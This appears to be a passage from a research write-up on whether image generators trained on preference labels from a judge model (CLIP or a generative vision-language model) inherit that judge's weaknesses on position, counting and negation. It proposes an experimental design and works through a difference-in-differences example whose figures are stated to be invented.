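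Dividing the position score by the two-object score, as the earlier estimates do, is only a rough correction because it assumes that both kinds of prompt produce both objects equally often. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the result is about 11%, which is suspiciously low. With only four possible relations, clearly separated objects placed at random should satisfy the prompt at least 25% of the time. The model may therefore leave out objects or overlap them more often on position prompts than on two-object prompts. If training removes these extra failures, the ratio rises even if the student has learned nothing about direction.

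GenEval already records whether both objects appear in each image, so researchers could report position accuracy for only the images that contain both. They should also report each direction separately. When IF-XL draws both objects, it tends to put the one mentioned first on the left, which makes it look competent on "left of" and poor on "right of".

Counting has a similar problem. If a student draws four vases but blurs one, the detector may give that vase a confidence of 0.85, drop it and count three. Training that sharpens the picture could turn this failure into a pass without changing how many vases the student draws.

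### An experiment that would separate the causes

The student should share no encoder with the judge. For images, that means using a generator such as IF, which encodes prompts with the language model T5 instead of CLIP. Every training run should start from the same copy of the student and use the same images and settings.

Most of the training pairs can be ordinary, but in a fixed share of them the two images should differ in only one property. For position, the judge chooses between a picture and its mirror image for a prompt that says "left". For number, an editor adds or removes one object. For negation, the same kitchen appears with and without a toaster. Kamath and colleagues' photographs for What'sUp, where only the object moves, are a good example to follow. People should check every edited pair, since a judge could otherwise pick an image because it has fewer editing faults.

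The judges should agree with people about equally often on ordinary pairs but differ on the property under study. CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B could suit, since Su and colleagues found that they predict human choices almost equally well but only Qwen2.5-VL-7B does better than chance on What'sUp. Equally accurate judges may still prefer different styles, so the experiment also needs a run in which CLIP labels the ordinary pairs and the edited ones are labelled by coin flip. Apart from chance variation, any difference between that run and the full CLIP run must come from CLIP's labels for number, position or negation.

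People who don't know which judge trained which student should then grade images for new prompts. They should mark separately whether the right objects are present, whether the image follows the prompt on number, position or what to leave out, and whether it looks good. Kamath and colleagues used a similar checklist for GenEval 2.

The experiment should also include a run known to pass something on. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* gave a critic a habit involving sunsets and tested whether students picked it up. If a student didn't pick up even a planted habit, a finding of no inherited blind spot would mean little, because the training might be too weak to pass on anything.

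### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gives the results below, which are invented. They show the percentage of images that people mark as correct. The rows for position and number include only images with the right objects.

| Property | Before training | Coin flips on edited pairs | CLIP's labels | Generative judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 40 | 44 | 44 | 62 |
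| Number | 50 | 54 | 61 | 66 |
| Negation | 50 | 54 | 38 | 72 |
| Right objects present | 70 | 80 | 80 | 83 |

The last row serves as a control, because both judges recognise objects well. A difference-in-differences calculation compares the gains under the two judges, then subtracts the same comparison for the control:

effect = (gain with CLIP − gain with generative judge) − (control gain with CLIP − control gain with generative judge)

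- Position: (4 − 22) − (10 − 13) = −15
- Number: (11 − 16) − (10 − 13) = −2
- Negation: (−12 − 22) − (10 − 13) = −31

The student scored 15 points lower on position with CLIP's labels than with the better judge's, but no lower than with labels assigned by coin flip. The student already had the weakness, and CLIP's labels failed to correct it. This would support the view that random errors cancel out.

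On number, CLIP's labels did 7 points better than coin flips and nearly as well as the generative judge's. This would support the view that a model can learn a skill from a judge that is bad at judging it.

Negation is the only inherited blind spot in the strict sense. The student's score on negation ended 12 points below where it started and 16 points below that of the run trained on coin-flip labels. Training on the better judge's labels prevented the decline.

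If position had also stayed near 40 under the generative judge, the likely cause would be either the student itself or training too weak to change it. A planted habit that did pass to the student would rule out weak training.

The subtraction assumes that a general improvement would raise the control and the property studied by the same number of points. Scores near 100% have less room to rise, so a comparison of odds is a useful check. For each property, this check divides the odds of a correct image under CLIP's labels by the odds under the generative judge's, then divides the result by the same ratio for the control. This gives 0.59 for position, 0.98 for number and 0.29 for negation. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the conclusions hold.

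With each figure based on 1,000 images, the standard error of each effect would be about 3 points, so the −2 for number could easily be due to chance. Training runs also vary, and measuring that variation would take several runs per judge. Even when *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* averaged four images per prompt, the standard error for a single trained model was 0.6 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.2 for FLUX.2-klein.

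To measure the effect of a shared encoder, researchers could repeat the whole experiment with a student that reads prompts through CLIP. Suppose the generative judge's labels raised that student's position score by only 6 points instead of 22. If the two students were otherwise alike, the 16-point difference would suggest that the encoder limits how much a student can learn from any judge's labels. Released generators differ in too many other ways for this comparison, so researchers would have to train two small ones from scratch that differ only in their text encoders. Kuchlous and colleagues' generator, with its three kinds of prompt, suggests that such models could be quite simple.
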